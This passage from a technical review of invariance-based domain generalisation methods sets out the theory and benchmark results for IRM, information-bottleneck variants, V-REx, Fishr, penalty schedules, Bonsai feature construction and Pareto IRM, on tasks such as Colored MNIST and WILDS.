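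The example works only with a loss that scores probabilities. If only the error rate counts, copying the spurious bit is the best way to use that bit in both environments, so it satisfies IRM's condition. The entropy comparison is also a little fragile, because a network that computed the exclusive-or internally would need only one bit, although the spurious bit would still give a lower error.

Some tasks need both criteria. Suppose the label and the background are each a noisy copy of an invariant bit, and the colour is a noisy copy of the label. Invariance excludes only the colour, and the preference for low entropy then excludes the background. Ahuja and colleagues prove a more general version of this for binary features.

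Their method, **IB-IRM**, minimises the entropy of the model's output in each environment, subject to IRM's condition and an upper limit on the average risk. Without IRM's condition, it becomes **IB-ERM**.

### What the theorems require

The theorems concern linear models and depend on each feature's support, the set of values it can take. A method "fails" if some of its optimal solutions do badly in an allowed environment.

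| Setting | ERM | IRM | IB-ERM | IB-IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification; invariant features can take new values | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Classification, fully informative; training covers every combination of features | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Classification, fully informative; only spurious features can take new values | Fails | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
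| Regression, partially informative | Fails | Succeeds | Fails | Succeeds |

The first row is an impossibility result for every deterministic algorithm. It assumes that the invariant features are bounded in training and that a gap separates the two classes. Suppose the true label is 1 when z₁ + z₂ > 0, and all the training points lie near (1, 1) or (−1, −1). The rule z₁ + 0.5z₂ > 0 fits them equally well, but the two rules disagree at (1, −1.5), and the training data cannot determine which is right. Linear regression is easier because its labels are numbers, which can determine the slope exactly.

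In the second row, a classifier that makes no errors in training also makes none in testing, even if it uses spurious features. In the third, the gap between the classes keeps a small weight on a spurious feature from causing errors in training, but the same weight can cause any number of errors in testing if the feature takes large enough values.

The bottleneck's success in that setting rests on a further assumption, that the spurious features equal a linear function of the invariant ones plus noise W. The noise is bounded, independent of the invariant features, and zero on average. The proof then goes as follows:

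1. Write the output of a classifier that uses spurious features as one part that depends on the invariant features, plus φ·W.
2. The classifier is right for both positive and negative values of φ·W, so dropping that term does not change its answers.
3. Adding independent noise to a quantity always raises its entropy. Dropping φ·W therefore lowers the entropy.
4. The solution with the lowest entropy puts no weight on spurious features.

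With label noise, "right" means right apart from that noise, and the limit on the risk must exactly equal the noise rate, which a developer would seldom know.

The result in the last row adds less than it seems to, because it requires more than 2d environments for d inputs, in sufficiently varied positions, and Arjovsky and colleagues had already proved that IRM works under these conditions. The bottleneck does not help the proof, though it does not undermine the result either. The claim that IB-IRM succeeds with both kinds of feature therefore combines a theorem about classification with one about regression.

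### From entropy to variance

Entropy is hard to minimise in a network. Ahuja and colleagues reach a practical objective in four steps:

1. Measure compression by entropy. For a representation Φ that is a fixed function of the input, I(X; Φ) = H(Φ) − H(Φ|X) = H(Φ), so its entropy equals its mutual information with the input.
2. Turn the constraints into penalties, which gives Σ_e [R_e + λ‖∇_w R_e‖² + νh_e(Φ)], where h_e is the entropy in environment e.
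3. Replace h_e with the entropy h of the pooled data. Knowing the environment can only reduce entropy on average, so this gives an upper bound.
4. Of all continuous distributions with a given variance, the Gaussian has the highest entropy, so h(Φ) ≤ ½ log(2πe·Var(Φ)). The bound rises with the variance, so penalise the variance.

The result is

Σ_e [ R_e(Φ) + λ‖∇_w R_e(w·Φ)‖² + γ·Var(Φ) ], with the gradient at w = 1.

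Setting γ to zero gives IRMv1, and setting λ to zero gives IB-ERM.

Variance is a loose substitute. Doubling every output quadruples the variance without adding any information. The penalty still works in the two-bit example, though by another route. Code the bits as −1 and +1, let a = w_inv + w_spu be the size of the output when the bits agree, and let b = w_inv − w_spu be its size when they disagree. With the exponential loss from their analysis, IB-ERM minimises

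p(e^(−a) + γa²) + (1 − p)(e^(−b) + γb²).

Both brackets have their minimum at the same value, so a = b and w_spu = 0. In effect, the penalty makes the same level of confidence best for every example, and only x_inv can produce it.

ERM also approaches w_spu = 0 here, but very slowly. With p = 0.9 and γ = 0.58, by the time IB-ERM's ratio of w_spu to w_inv is guaranteed to have fallen to 0.001, ERM's ratio is still at least 0.09. The penalty discourages overconfidence in general, which may be why Yoshida and Naganuma (2024) found in *Towards Understanding Variants of Invariant Risk Minimization through the Lens of Calibration* that IB-IRM had the most consistent calibration across environments.

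On the two-bit version of the original Colored MNIST, with half the squared error as the loss, the variance penalty only multiplies ERM's predictor by 1/(1 + 2γ). The weights on colour and shape shrink by the same factor, so the model still classifies 10% of test images correctly at every γ.

### The linear unit tests

Aubin, Słowik and colleagues (2021), in *Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery*, built six small problems for testing such methods. By default, each problem has five invariant inputs, five spurious inputs, and three training environments with 10,000 examples each. The test data come from the same environments, but with the spurious inputs shuffled among the examples.

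- Example 1 is regression with causes and effects of the label.
- Example 2 imitates cows and camels. Animals stand on their usual background 95%, 97% and 99% of the time, and the animal inputs are a hundred times smaller than the background inputs.
- Example 3 is a linear relative of the Spirals task. Every environment has its own spurious pattern, which separates the classes by a wider margin than the invariant inputs do.

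Each example also has a scrambled version, which rotates the inputs so that no single input is purely invariant or spurious.

With three environments, ERM, IRMv1, IGA and the AND-mask all failed on Examples 2 and 3. In Aubin and colleagues' further runs, IRMv1 and the AND-mask came close to the optimum on Example 3 once there were about six environments, but the AND-mask did poorly under scrambling. IGA improved on Example 2 with more environments, but scrambling removed that gain. This is odd, since scrambling is a rotation, which leaves IGA's penalty unchanged. The cause may be the Adam optimiser, which rescales each coordinate separately.

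Ahuja and colleagues ran the bottleneck methods with the same protocol, which has 20 random settings, selection on held-out data from the training environments, and 50 repetitions. The oracle is ERM trained on data with the spurious inputs already shuffled. The error measure is squared error for Example 1 and the share of wrong answers for the other examples.

| Test error | ERM | IB-ERM | IRM | IB-IRM | Oracle |
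|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example 1, 3 environments | 13.36 | 12.96 | 11.15 | 11.68 | 10.42 |
| Example 2, 3 environments | 0.42 | 0.00 | 0.45 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Example 2 scrambled, 3 environments | 0.45 | 0.00 | 0.45 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| Example 3, 3 environments | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.01 |
| Example 2, 6 environments | 0.37 | 0.02 | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.00 |
| Example 2 scrambled, 6 environments | 0.46 | 0.02 | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.00 |
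| Example 3, 6 environments | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.01 |

Example 2 is the only one of the three with fully informative features, and the bottleneck makes a large difference there. With three environments, IRM has an error of 0.45, the same as a classifier would get by looking only at the background.

This failure differs slightly from the one the theorems describe. Cows on sand and camels on grass both occur in training, so training covers the combinations in the test data, and ERM's ideal solution would do well. Aubin and colleagues give a more practical reason for the failure. The animal inputs are so small that using them takes very large weights, which gradient descent is slow to reach. The result on learning speed therefore explains the experiment better than the result on support does.

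The rise in IB-IRM's error from 0.00 to 0.43 with six environments is also a practical failure. IB-ERM is the special case λ = 0, so the search over two penalty weights could have found good solutions but did not. Other approaches besides compression can also pass the test. *Provable Domain Generalization via Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (2022) reports oracle performance on both versions of Example 2 with only a few environments, using a method that recovers the subspace of invariant features.

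### Results on images

| Test accuracy (%) | ERM | IB-ERM | IRM | IB-IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST, ten classes | 60.3 | 71.8 | 61.5 | 71.8 |
| Colored MNIST, original | 16.8 | 50.2 | 67.0 | 67.7 |
| Terra Incognita | 49.8 | 56.4 | 54.6 | 54.1 |
| COCO with coloured backgrounds | 22.7 | 31.7 | 18.5 | 25.1 |

On the ten-class task, both bottleneck methods gain 11.5 points. A network trained on images whose colours carry no information reaches 99.0%, so the gain closes only about 30% of the gap to that network. The scores are nearly the same whether the settings are chosen on training or test data. Because the features are fully informative, the right predictor does as well as any other on the training data, so training data can identify good settings.

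For the original task, by contrast, the scores in the table rely on settings chosen with data from the test environment. When Ahuja and colleagues chose the settings on training data instead, all four methods scored below 20%. IB-ERM's 50.2%, though much higher than ERM's score, is what a model would score by giving the same answer to every image. A strong variance penalty can produce such a model, and choosing settings on test data would favour it over one that relies on colour.

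The Terra Incognita test uses Beery and colleagues' camera-trap photographs, with one location held out and three runs per method. ERM's standard deviation is 4.4 points, so IB-ERM's lead over ERM is suggestive at best. The COCO task shows ten kinds of object on coloured backgrounds. Each kind appears on its usual colour in 80% of training images, and the test images use colours that never occur in training. The spurious feature therefore takes new values, as in the theorem, which makes this the image experiment that best matches the theory. IB-ERM beats ERM by nine points over four runs without any tuning.

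### When the spurious feature is the simpler one

The theorem for classification assumes that a spurious feature is an invariant feature plus noise, so the spurious feature carries extra information that the bottleneck can compress away. Deng and Jia (2022), in *Counterfactual Supervision-based Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, reverse this relation. In their first counterexample, the spurious feature is always −2 in one training environment and 2 in the other. The invariant feature is the spurious feature plus or minus 1, and the label is 1 when the invariant feature is positive.

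The sign of the spurious feature then gives the right label in both environments. Its entropy within each environment is zero, so the bottleneck selects it. In a test environment where the spurious feature is always 1 and the noise is plus or minus 2, the resulting classifier is wrong half the time.

Deng and Jia prove that IB-IRM, like ERM, IRM and IB-ERM, fails whenever a linear rule on the spurious features separates the training labels and these features have lower entropy than the invariant ones in each environment. They add that, in one of their settings, such a rule probably exists if the number of environments is less than half the number of spurious dimensions. This objection is serious because images have many dimensions. *Tackling Distribution Shifts in Task-Oriented Communication with Information Bottleneck* (2024) makes the same point about Colored MNIST, where colour has lower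 entropy than the shape of a digit. It adds a penalty on the information that the environment gives about the label once the features are known.

Deng and Jia's remedy trains a model with IB-ERM and finds which directions of the input the model uses. It then takes one example, sets those directions first to a large negative value and then to a large positive one, and asks a person to label each version. If the two labels are the same, the model was using spurious features, so the method removes those directions and starts again. It works with a single environment if a person can label such artificial inputs.

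On one synthetic task with simple spurious features and three environments, the average error was 0.00 for this method, 0.33 for IB-IRM, 0.40 for ERM and 0.50 for IB-ERM, so adding compression alone to ERM increased the error. On Colored MNIST, this method reached 60.0% accuracy and IB-IRM reached 43.8%, though IB-IRM's accuracy varied widely between runs. IB-ERM and ERM both scored 9.9%.

### Other measures of information

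Li, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *Invariant Information Bottleneck for Domain Generalization*, express both the invariance and bottleneck criteria in terms of mutual information and derive a loss that suits nonlinear classifiers. One aim is to avoid relying on spurious features that look invariant in the training environments. They report large gains over IRM on synthetic data with such features.

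*Conditional entropy minimization principle for learning domain invariant representation features* (2022) penalises H(Z|Y), the entropy of the features Z given the label Y. Since H(Z) = I(Z; Y) + H(Z|Y), this does not penalise the information that Z carries about the label. The paper assumes that the learned features are a linear mixture of invariant and spurious features, which are independent given the label. The two-bit Colored MNIST meets the independence condition, but minimising H(Z|Y) alone would still favour colour over shape there, because shape has an entropy of 0.81 bits given the label, while colour has 0.47 bits in one training environment and 0.72 in the other.

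*Causally-Aware Information Bottleneck for Domain Adaptation* (2026) restricts the encoder to the target's Markov blanket instead of comparing environments. Given the variables in this blanket, the target is independent of all the others. But a Markov blanket normally includes the target's direct effects, so in the original Colored MNIST it would include colour, which is a direct effect of the label.

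*Domain Generalization via Text-Anchored Information Bottleneck* (2026) argues that a large model has enough capacity to learn a separate pathway for each environment, all leading to the same answer. The AND-mask is meant to prevent a similar patchwork of shortcuts. The paper removes image-based guidance from the training signal because that guidance varies with the environment, and uses a bottleneck to reduce the capacity available for separate pathways.

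### Compressing too much

A bottleneck can also remove features that the model needs. *Why Domain Generalization Fail?* (2025) argues that a bottleneck helps only when there are many diverse training environments. Otherwise, the model tends to keep simple features such as textures and backgrounds and lose causal ones such as shape. *Refining the Information Bottleneck via Adversarial Information Separation* (2026) describes a dilemma in choosing the bottleneck's strength, since a tight one discards subtle but useful features and a loose one lets noise through. It proposes recovering the discarded features layer by layer.

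Compression has another drawback when there is only one training environment. *Domain Feature Collapse* (2025) considers features that identify the environment and are independent of those that determine the class. For instance, if all the scans come from one hospital, the marks left by its scanner do not help predict the diagnosis. The paper proves that full compression removes all information about such features. The model then cannot detect that a new scan comes from another hospital.

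## Penalty schedules and Pareto optimisation: when the penalty and the fit pull apart

The earlier sections mostly compared the solutions that different objectives favour, but a network trained on the average risk plus a penalty often doesn't reach the solution its objective favours. The gradients of the two terms tend to push the weights in different directions, so the result depends on when the penalty starts and how strong it is.

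### Opposing gradients

In the two-bit version of Colored MNIST, let the model output s times the shape bit plus c times the colour bit. With half the squared error as the loss, the average risk has the gradient

(s + 0.35c − 0.5, 0.35s + c − 0.7),

and the V-REx penalty, the variance of the two training risks, is 0.0025c²(2 − s)². Partway through training, at s = c = 0.3, the gradients are:

| | Shape weight | Colour weight |
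|---|---|---|
| Average risk | −0.095 | −0.295 |
| V-REx penalty times 100 | −0.077 | +0.434 |
| Sum | −0.172 | +0.139 |

Gradient descent on the risk alone would raise both weights, and would raise the colour weight faster. The penalty pushes the colour weight down, and the angle between the two gradients is about 152 degrees. At β = 100 the penalty outweighs the risk, so the colour weight falls and the average risk rises. Below β = 68 the colour weight keeps growing.

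The same conflict occurs in real networks. In *Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2022) compared the gradient of the average risk with the gradients of seven penalties, including IRMv1, V-REx, IGA and Fishr, and found conflicts for all seven.

### Too early and too late

With IRMv1, a large penalty can stall training at the start. In the two-bit task, the penalty is zero only for the right predictor (s = 0.5, c = 0) and the predictor that always outputs 0. With λ = 10,000, a model that starts near zero stalls at a shape weight of about 0.0001. The direct route to the right predictor passes through s = 0.25, where the weighted penalty is 78, but using shape lowers the summed risks by only 0.25 in total.

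A model that starts from the ERM solution (0.29 on shape and 0.60 on colour) avoids the trap. From there, the penalty keeps falling along a curved valley to about 0.51 on shape and 0.01 on colour. It therefore makes sense to train normally first and apply a large penalty later, even though the first stage teaches the model to use colour.

The usual schedule on Colored MNIST does this with a sudden jump. In their search, Arjovsky and colleagues settled on 190 passes of ordinary training, followed by a penalty weight of about 91,000. Krueger and colleagues found that about 100 passes worked best in their runs, and call the timing critical. A gradual exponential schedule did significantly worse than the jump.

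They argue that a penalty applied too early, before the network has learned any predictive features, pushes it towards a constant output. If the penalty comes too late, the network has started to memorise the training images, which leaves hardly any difference in risk to penalise. In their long ERM runs, the V-REx and IRMv1 penalties both shrank even though neither was part of the objective.

This suggests raising the penalty when the gap between training and validation accuracy begins to grow, a rule that needs no test data. On Colored MNIST that moment coincided with the best test accuracy. But Krueger and colleagues formed the hypothesis by looking at those same runs, and they say it needs testing on another task.

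Zhang, Lopez-Paz and Bottou (2022), in *Rich Feature Construction for the Optimization-Generalization Dilemma*, tested nine methods on Colored MNIST, each with warm-ups of 0 to 250 passes over the data and five penalty weights. They chose the weight and the stopping point by test accuracy. Without a warm-up, all nine methods failed at every weight. For most methods the smallest weight was 1,000, so the experiment doesn't rule out that a weak penalty could work from the start. The best warm-up length varied between methods, and too long a warm-up could lower accuracy by more than 20 points.

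They also tried starting from a good solution, by training a network on images without colour and then continuing on the coloured images with the largest penalty weight in the search. Test accuracy gradually fell for the six methods they plotted, so penalties that were too strong for training from scratch were still too weak to stop a good network from getting worse.

Part of that drift may come from the optimiser, because Adam enlarges its steps when gradients are small. When Chen and colleagues repeated the test with plain gradient descent, V-REx kept its accuracy. IGA still lost accuracy on the standard task, and both IGA and IRMv1 lost accuracy on a variant with 10% label noise instead of 25%.

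Whether any penalty weight is right depends on the features. Wang and colleagues, who apply the physics of phase transitions to these objectives, derive a threshold for the kind of penalty that can remove a feature completely. In their simplest model, the feature disappears at the strength

λ_c = (a²/μ − μ)/γ,

where a is the feature's correlation with the label, γ its sensitivity to the environment, and μ the strength of the ordinary penalty on large weights. Take μ = 0.1. A shortcut with a = 0.7 and γ = 0.1 disappears at 48, and a stable feature with a = 0.5 and γ = 0.001 at 2,400. Any strength in between keeps only the stable feature. If the stable feature were as sensitive as the shortcut, it would disappear first, at 24, and no strength would work. They class IGA among the penalties with such a threshold, and Fishr among those that only shrink a shortcut.

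### Building the features first

Zhang and colleagues propose to stop relying on the warm-up to find useful features. Their algorithm, nicknamed Bonsai, collects a varied set of features before any penalty applies:

1. Train a network on the pooled data until it starts to overfit, and split the training examples into those it gets right and those it gets wrong.
2. Train a new network to minimise the larger of the two groups' losses. The first network's features fail on one group, so the new network has to find others.
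3. Split the examples again by the new network's answers, and repeat for a chosen number of rounds.
4. Train one final network to reproduce the answers of all the earlier ones from a single shared representation.
5. Start the penalised training from that representation, either adjusting it or freezing it and training only the last layer.

On Colored MNIST the first network learns colour, so the two groups are roughly the images where colour matches the label and those where it does not. No rule based on colour does well on both groups. The second network therefore learns shape, much as group DRO does when given the label-colour groups.

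| Test accuracy on Colored MNIST (%) | Random start | ERM warm-up | Bonsai | Bonsai, frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRMv1 | 54.0 | 68.9 | 66.5 | 69.9 |
| V-REx | 53.1 | 69.3 | 70.3 | 69.9 |
| IGA | 51.8 | 50.7 | 69.4 | 70.0 |
| Fishr | 53.9 | 69.2 | 70.2 | 69.4 |
| ERM | 27.3 | 27.3 | 43.4 | 35.6 |

Zhang and colleagues chose all these settings on the test data, which favours the warm-up column because its results depend heavily on the number of passes. Even so, the new features stop IGA from failing and add about a point to the others. A network trained without colour reaches 72.1%.

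To test whether the second network is enough without the penalties, Zhang and colleagues changed the noise so that shape predicts the label better than colour. A method that always uses the second-easiest feature fell from 70.9% to 51.0%, while V-REx on frozen Bonsai features reached 84.0% and ERM on the same features 71.7%. The penalty helps here because it can choose the right feature whichever round found it.

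The penalties helped less on the real images of Camelyon17, the tumour-detection task with tissue slides from several hospitals. With settings chosen on held-out training data, ERM scored 66.6% and V-REx after a warm-up 69.1%, with standard deviations of 8 to 10 points. On frozen features from two Bonsai rounds, ERM scored 78.2%, IRMv1 78.0% and V-REx 77.9%, with standard deviations below 3 points, so all of the gain came from the features. A third round lowered the scores to about 73%, so the number of rounds is another setting to choose.

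### A failure that no schedule can fix

Good features and good timing help only if the right predictor scores best under the objective. Chen and colleagues start from a case where IRMv1 fails this condition, using the two-bit environments of Kamath and colleagues. Shape disagrees with the label 10% of the time in every environment. Colour disagrees 11% of the time in one training environment and 40% in the other, so the two environments are written (0.1, 0.11) and (0.1, 0.4).

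The correlation between shape and label is a = 0.8. IRMv1's penalty is zero in both environments only if c = 0 or s = 1/(2a). The second option gives s = 0.625 and c = 0.33, a predictor that uses colour. The table compares this predictor with the ERM solution and the intended predictor.

| | ERM | IRMv1's choice | Shape only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights on shape and colour | 0.72, 0.21 | 0.625, 0.33 | 0.8, 0 |
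| Risk, colour wrong 11% of the time | 0.136 | 0.121 | 0.180 |
| Risk, colour wrong 40% of the time | 0.187 | 0.217 | 0.180 |
| Average training risk | 0.162 | 0.169 | 0.180 |
| IRMv1 penalty | 0.00016 | 0 | 0 |
| Variance of the training risks | 0.0007 | 0.0023 | 0 |
| Risk, colour wrong 90% of the time (test) | 0.276 | 0.382 | 0.180 |

The shape-only solution and the one IRMv1 selects both have zero penalty, but IRMv1's has the lower average risk. A solution is **Pareto optimal** if no other is at least as good on every objective and better on one. The shape-only solution is not Pareto optimal for penalty and average risk, so no penalty weight or schedule makes it the best solution. More environments of this kind would not help, because the weights 0.625 and 0.33 do not depend on how reliable colour is. The extra zero-penalty solution exists only if a² exceeds one half, which means label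 noise below 14.6% (or above 85.4%, where shape is reliably wrong). The original Colored MNIST has 25% label noise, so it lacks this extra solution and IRMv1 works there.

Adding the variance of the risks as a third objective makes the shape-only choice Pareto optimal again, because its variance is zero and that of IRMv1's choice is not. With a weighted sum, the shape-only choice has a lower total than IRMv1's once the weight on the variance exceeds about 4.8. Chen and colleagues call the combination of the average risk and both penalties **IRMX**.

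Their proposition states that in every two-bit problem of this kind, both penalties are zero for exactly the predictors that satisfy IRM's original condition. For squared error, this is because a zero IRMv1 penalty requires c = 0 or s = 1/(2a), and equal risks require c = 0 or s = 1/a. Since s cannot equal both, c must be zero. That leaves the shape predictor and the predictor that always outputs 0, and minimising the average risk rules out the latter. The argument needs only two different training environments.

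The proposition covers only two input bits, exact distributions and label noise that is the same everywhere. The proof also assumes that flipping both input bits flips the sign of the output. Without this symmetry, other predictors satisfy both conditions under squared error, though the shape-only predictor still has the lowest risk among them. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that V-REx alone already picks the right predictor in the example. They keep IRMv1 because, in their experiments, V-REx lost accuracy faster than IRMv1 when they made the two environments of Colored MNIST more alike.

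### What a weighted sum cannot reach

Suppose that training could reach only three predictors.

| | Average risk | Penalty | Sum at weight 0.2 | Sum at weight 0.4 | Sum at weight 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| C | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

All three are Pareto optimal, but B never has the lowest weighted sum. The minimum switches from A to C as the weight rises past 0.4. In a plot of risk against penalty, minimising a weighted sum means sliding a straight line towards the origin until it last touches the set of solutions. The line never stops at B because B is farther from the origin than the line from A to C, in a non-convex part of the **Pareto front** (the objective values of all the Pareto optimal solutions).

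Chen and colleagues argue that adding penalties makes the desired solution more likely to be in such a part. This can happen only if that solution has a penalty above zero, like B. A solution with zero penalties is at the edge of the front, like C, and a large enough weight will favour it. Chen and colleagues expect penalties above zero in practice because data are noisy.

### Adjusting the weights during training

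Their optimiser takes a preference for each objective instead of a fixed weight. It looks for a Pareto optimal solution where each objective times its preference gives the same number. In the table, equal preferences select B, whose risk and penalty are both 0.5. Training has two phases:

1. Train on the average risk alone for a set number of passes.
2. From then on, compute the average risk and both penalties at each step, along with a separate gradient for each. The gradients of the last layer are enough.
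3. Multiply each of the three values by its preference, and divide by the total to get shares. If the shares are equal, the balance is right.
4. Work out which values have to fall relative to the others to make the shares more equal.
5. Solve a small linear programme for three weights that are not negative and add up to 1. The combined step should restore the balance as fast as possible without raising the value that is furthest above its target.
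6. Update the network with those weights, and return to step 2.

The default preferences are 1 for the average risk, 10¹⁰ for the IRMv1 penalty and 10¹² for the variance. For a model with a risk of 0.4, perfect balance would require an IRMv1 penalty of 4 × 10⁻¹¹ and a variance of 4 × 10⁻¹³. In effect, these defaults make the optimiser push both penalties as close to zero as it can while still taking the risk into account.

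A companion rule selects the final model, since validation accuracy on the training environments favours models that rely on shortcuts. The rule discards the early steps of each run and picks the step whose losses best fit the preferences. It then drops runs whose validation accuracy is below a threshold and chooses the best-fitting step from the remaining runs. For selection, Chen and colleagues set the preferences from the losses in earlier runs, but weight the penalties about a hundred times more than those losses imply.

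### Gains and ablations

Chen and colleagues first tested the optimiser on Colored MNIST and on a variant with 10% label noise, where IRMv1 should fail. They chose the settings using data similar to the test data.

| Test accuracy (%) | Colored MNIST | 10% label noise |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 17.1 | 73.3 |
| IRMv1 | 67.3 | 76.8 |
| V-REx | 68.6 | 82.9 |
| IRMX, fixed weights | 65.8 | 81.6 |
| Pareto IRM | 69.2 | 83.7 |
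| Trained without colour | 72.2 | 86.5 |

V-REx alone achieves most of Pareto IRM's improvement over IRMv1, as expected from the two-bit example. Pareto IRM beats V-REx by less than a point on each task, which is within the spread between runs. Adaptive weights do help when the penalties are combined, since the combination with fixed weights did worse than V-REx alone. A search over seven values for each penalty weight and six warm-up lengths found no fixed setting that beat Pareto IRM.

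The adaptive optimiser's advantage over fixed weights grows with the number of penalties. When Chen and colleagues combined IRMv1, V-REx, Fishr and the information bottleneck, fixed weights gave 50.0% and 69.6% on the two tasks, while the adaptive optimiser gave 66.9% and 83.5%. Adding the selection rule raised these to 68.6% and 85.3%. But the two extra penalties did not improve the first task, so it is still necessary to choose a suitable penalty rather than just add more.

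The larger test used six datasets from WILDS, a collection of tasks with shifts that occur in practice. The score is accuracy for Camelyon17 and RxRx1 (cell images from different laboratory batches), worst-group accuracy for CivilComments (toxic comments) and FMoW (satellite images), an F1 score for iWildCam (animals in camera traps), and a correlation for PovertyMap (wealth from satellite images).

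| | Camelyon17 | CivilComments | FMoW | iWildCam | PovertyMap | RxRx1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 70.3 | 56.0 | 32.3 | 30.8 | 0.45 | 29.9 |
| Group DRO | 68.4 | 70.0 | 30.8 | 23.8 | 0.39 | 23.0 |
| IRMv1 | 64.2 | 66.3 | 30.0 | 15.1 | 0.43 | 8.2 |
| V-REx | 71.5 | 64.9 | 27.2 | 27.6 | 0.40 | 7.5 |
| Fish | 74.3 | 73.9 | 34.6 | 24.8 | 0.43 | 10.1 |
| IRMX, fixed weights | 67.0 | 74.3 | 33.7 | 26.6 | 0.45 | 28.7 |
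| Pareto IRM | 74.0 | 75.2 | 35.5 | 27.9 | 0.47 | 28.8 |

Pareto IRM had the best average rank of the nine methods compared, at 2.17. LISA, which mixes training examples instead of adding a penalty, had an average rank of 2.67. Pareto IRM beat IRMX on all six datasets, though the standard deviations on Camelyon17 are about 7 points. ERM still did better than Pareto IRM on iWildCam and RxRx1.

The RxRx1 column looks odd because IRMv1 and V-REx each score about 8, while IRMX, their sum with fixed weights, scores 28.7. Chen and colleagues took most of the baseline scores from earlier papers but ran IRMX in their own code, so a difference in training procedure, such as the warm-up, probably explains much of the gap.

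Across a grid of nine fixed-weight settings on FMoW, worst-region accuracy ranged from 13.1% to 34.4%, compared with 35.5% for Pareto IRM. On CivilComments, the best fixed setting reached 74.3%, within a percentage point of Pareto IRM. The adaptive weights therefore seem to help more by removing the need to search over fixed weights than by improving on the best fixed setting.

The selection rule had its largest effect on Colored MNIST when only training data were available. Accuracy in the environment where colour agrees 10% of the time rose from 9.9% to 24.2% for IRMv1 and from 9.9% to 22.6% for Fishr, but both models were still far worse than guessing. On PACS and Terra Incognita, accuracy in the worst environment rose by 0 to 3.1 points.

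### Costs and alternatives

The method replaces the penalty weights with preferences, which the user also has to choose. Chen and colleagues found it fairly robust to this choice on Colored MNIST, but on WILDS they varied the preference for IRMv1 between 10⁸ and 10¹² across datasets. With small batches, the unbiased estimate of the IRMv1 penalty can come out negative, which the optimiser cannot handle, so the code multiplies negative values by a negative constant whose size also needs tuning. Computing a separate gradient for every objective takes extra time and memory, and on iWildCam and RxRx1 Chen and colleagues had to freeze the features after the first phase.

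There are few independent tests. Yoshida and Naganuma compared IRM variants on Colored MNIST, and Pareto IRM was among those whose confidence was about equally well calibrated in training and test environments. They also found that the variants gained test accuracy only by losing training accuracy, and concluded that none had learned invariant features. That conclusion doesn't follow on this task, because even a perfect shape model has lower training accuracy than one that uses colour.

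Recent work mostly replaces fixed weights with constraints. *Position: Adopt Constraints Over Fixed Penalties in Deep Learning* (2025) recommends stating the largest acceptable penalty ε and training on

R + λ(penalty − ε),

where λ is now a multiplier that training adjusts. It rises while the penalty exceeds ε and falls, though never below zero, once there is slack. A developer may find a limit on the penalty easier to specify than a weight. In one of the paper's examples, no fixed weight in a sweep hit the target of 70%. The multiplier doesn't remove the geometric problem, however. With the three predictors above and a limit of 0.5, it would hover around 0.4 while the solution switched between A and C, because B never has the lowest sum.

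*Out-of-distribution Generalization for Total Variation based Invariant Risk Minimization* (2025) applies a similar idea to a variant of IRM that penalises the absolute size of the gradient instead of its square. It argues that the right penalty weight depends on the features the network has learned so far, so the weight becomes a function of the feature extractor's parameters, and training adjusts that function along with the network. Yoshida and Slavakis, by contrast, keep the weights fixed, and the variance form of their extrapolated IRMv1 penalty adds another weight to tune.

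## Which shifts each method assumes

Environments can differ in their inputs, in what a spurious feature predicts, in the proportions of the labels, or in how noisy the labels are. No method here suits all four kinds of shift, and most can penalize a correct predictor when the environments differ in a way the method doesn't suit. The table lists the shifts each method can handle in theory, which are often more than experiments have shown.

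| Method | What it makes equal or small | Changes it should withstand | Changes it does not address | When it works against a correct predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | The largest training risk | Covariate shift and changed label proportions, within mixtures of its groups; concept shift, if the groups combine label and spurious feature | A spurious link outside the range of those mixtures | One environment has noisier labels and the model cannot fit them all |
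| REx | Differences between risks | Covariate and concept shift of the kinds seen in training, including larger ones | Kinds of change that the training environments do not show | Label noise differs, or one environment has more of the harder inputs or labels |
| AND-mask | Updates on which the gradients' signs disagree | A different shortcut in each environment | A shortcut that varies only in strength; covariate shift | Label noise makes the signs disagree on a useful feature |
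| IGA and Fish | Differences between average gradients (Fish does this indirectly, through inner products) | Concept shift through a spurious feature | Covariate shift | Label proportions differ, or an unused spurious feature would help by different amounts |
| Fishr | Differences between gradient variances | Concept shift through a spurious feature | Kinds of change that the training environments do not show | Label noise differs, or a useful feature is more common in one environment |
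| Information bottleneck with IRM | IRM's penalty and the information kept | Concept shift, and spurious features that take new values | New values of the invariant features | Label proportions differ, or the spurious feature is simpler than the invariant one |
| Pareto IRM | Average risk, IRMv1's penalty and the variance of risks | The changes that IRMv1 or V-REx withstands | Kinds of change that the training environments do not show | Label noise or label proportions differ |

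Noise levels that differ between environments mainly affect methods that compare the sizes of errors, such as REx and Fishr. IRM tolerates these differences if the model predicts from causes of the label.

Shifts in label proportions are a problem for IRM. Suppose that 90% of camels and 10% of cows have a visible hump in every environment. Where half the animals are camels, an animal with a hump is a camel 90% of the time. Where only a tenth are camels, it is a camel 50% of the time. Camels and cows look the same in both environments, but the best prediction from a hump differs, so the hump fails IRM's condition. A rule that labels every humped animal a camel and every other animal a cow is wrong 10% of the time in both environments, so its V-REx penalty is zero. If cows were harder to recognise than camels, the error rates would differ between environments and V-REx would penalise the rule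 too.

*Fishr* argues that gradient-based methods have an advantage here over methods that match only the features, because a gradient depends on the label. Fishr's low accuracy on the class-imbalanced Colored MNIST showed that this advantage has limits.

### When only the inputs change

Under pure covariate shift, P(Y|X) is the same in every environment, so the best predictor from the whole input is also the same everywhere. A representation that keeps the whole input therefore meets IRM's condition. Since the condition rules out none of the input, there is no reason to expect IRM to do better than ERM. According to *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, Arjovsky and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

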